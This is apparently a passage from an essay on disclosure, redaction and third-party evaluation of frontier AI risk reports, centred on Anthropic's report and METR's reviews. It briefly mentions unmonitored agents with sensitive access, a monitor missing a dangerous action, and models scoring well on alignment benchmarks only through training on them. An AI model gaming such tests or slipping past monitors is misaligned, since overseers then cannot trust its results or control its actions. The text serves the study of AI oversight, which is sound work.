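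A careful member of the public could have examined the structure of the argument, found its weak points and noticed where Anthropic was unsure. They could also have suspected that the redacted passages were unfavourable, as the theory of disclosure recommends, but they couldn't have known how unfavourable, or whether Anthropic had removed them only for security reasons.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. The reviewers disclosed at the top of the review that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

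The public version of Anthropic's risk report contained damaging facts. Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", and disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Laws or companies' own policies can evidently lead them to disclose specific failures, but it is far harder for readers to use a public report to check a general judgement such as "risk is low".

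### One estimate in two versions

In the same August report, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, it described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that overall the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

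Both versions are compatible with a best estimate of about 1.9, so the public sentence wasn't necessarily false. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. ISED, Canada's industry department, includes uncertainty in its minimum list for this kind of case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect.

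METR had much better access for this work than for the October review. From 12 August to 29 October it received internal training metrics, scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave a figure of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

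Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

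METR limited the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table is more informative than an unexplained blank field because it shows readers which parts of the conclusion they must take on trust. Such disclosures also help readers distinguish between assessments that would otherwise look equally well supported. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

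### Reasons to withhold

ISED recommends openness by default but gives three reasons for evaluators to withhold some information. Some test sets contain dangerous material, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Detailed accounts of how testers got around a model's protections could serve as instructions for attackers. Publishing test questions also risks contamination.

For each case the department suggests something to publish instead. An evaluator with a secret set of weapons questions can explain how experts wrote and checked them, give summary data about them and perhaps add invented examples. The evaluator can also release different amounts of detail to different readers:

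| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, without details that would help someone misuse the model |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations | More sensitive material, under controls |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including the vulnerabilities it needs to fix |

This tiered approach addresses the worry about misuse fairly well, since the developer can fix a weakness without the public learning of it. It works less well when the developer is the one being criticized. If the company receives every detail of its own failures while the public receives only a summary the company has approved, the company is under little outside pressure to act. The middle tier then matters most, and its members need enough staff and expertise to read and understand what they are given.

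To deal with contamination, the department proposes keeping part of a benchmark private as a control. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. The method needs a large private part. In a hypothetical benchmark of 400 questions, split at random, a model scores 85% on the public part and 75% on the private part. With 50 private questions, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 12.6 points, so the gap could be chance. With 200, the margin falls to 7.8 points and the contamination would be detectable. Another reason to withhold a large share, according to ISED, is that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

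Commercial secrecy isn't among the department's three reasons, though SB 53 and the EU Code both allow it. It is the hardest reason for an outsider to assess. Biologists can usually agree that a set of weapons questions is dangerous, but only the company knows how much a training metric would help a rival, and the company benefits from overstating it. Anthropic's stated reason combines commercial and safety concerns, because a faster race between developers could increase risk. Anthropic may well be sincere, but the same argument could justify withholding almost any evidence about capabilities.

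### Access and open evidence

By late September 2026, leading developers had promised outside evaluators much deeper access to their operations. On 29 September Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo points out that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. SB 53 has a similar gap, because its public report on a model is due when the company releases it, while summaries of the risks from internal use go to a state emergency office.

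Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of evaluators' access to AI companies useful. The distinction in its title helps when reading company reports. Spending weeks inside a company gives an evaluator the opportunity to gather evidence, but readers get evidence about the model only through what the evaluator tested, found and was free to publish.

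METR's summary for the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, shows that an evaluation labelled "independent" can still involve the developer closely. METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, and its judgement may have been excellent, but readers of a database that labelled the summary only "third-party" would not learn how Anthropic was involved.

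In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the fullest argument for publishing the evidence itself. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Good results on alignment benchmarks, for instance, may mean only that models were trained to do well on those benchmarks. In her view, regulators need much more concrete evidence about what companies do and how well it works before they can enforce a standard.

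Cotra expects three benefits from publishing that evidence. Companies could copy and test one another's safety methods, which they can't easily share in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed because they gain less from going fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to accept its interpretation.

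She concedes that full openness isn't achievable. METR's team published an appendix on the methods it used to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code. Evaluators generally have to work around redactions and limited staff time.

The first benefit Cotra names conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, because both depend on rivals learning from what a company publishes. The conflict is milder for some kinds of evidence. A detailed account of how a monitor missed a dangerous action would help other companies build better monitors but would do little to help them train stronger models. Evidence about how fast a company's research is accelerating is much harder to separate from the methods behind the acceleration. Cotra's case is therefore strongest for examples like those that changed the reviewers' minds about Anthropic's monitoring,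 provided that a company can describe a failure without showing attackers how to repeat it.
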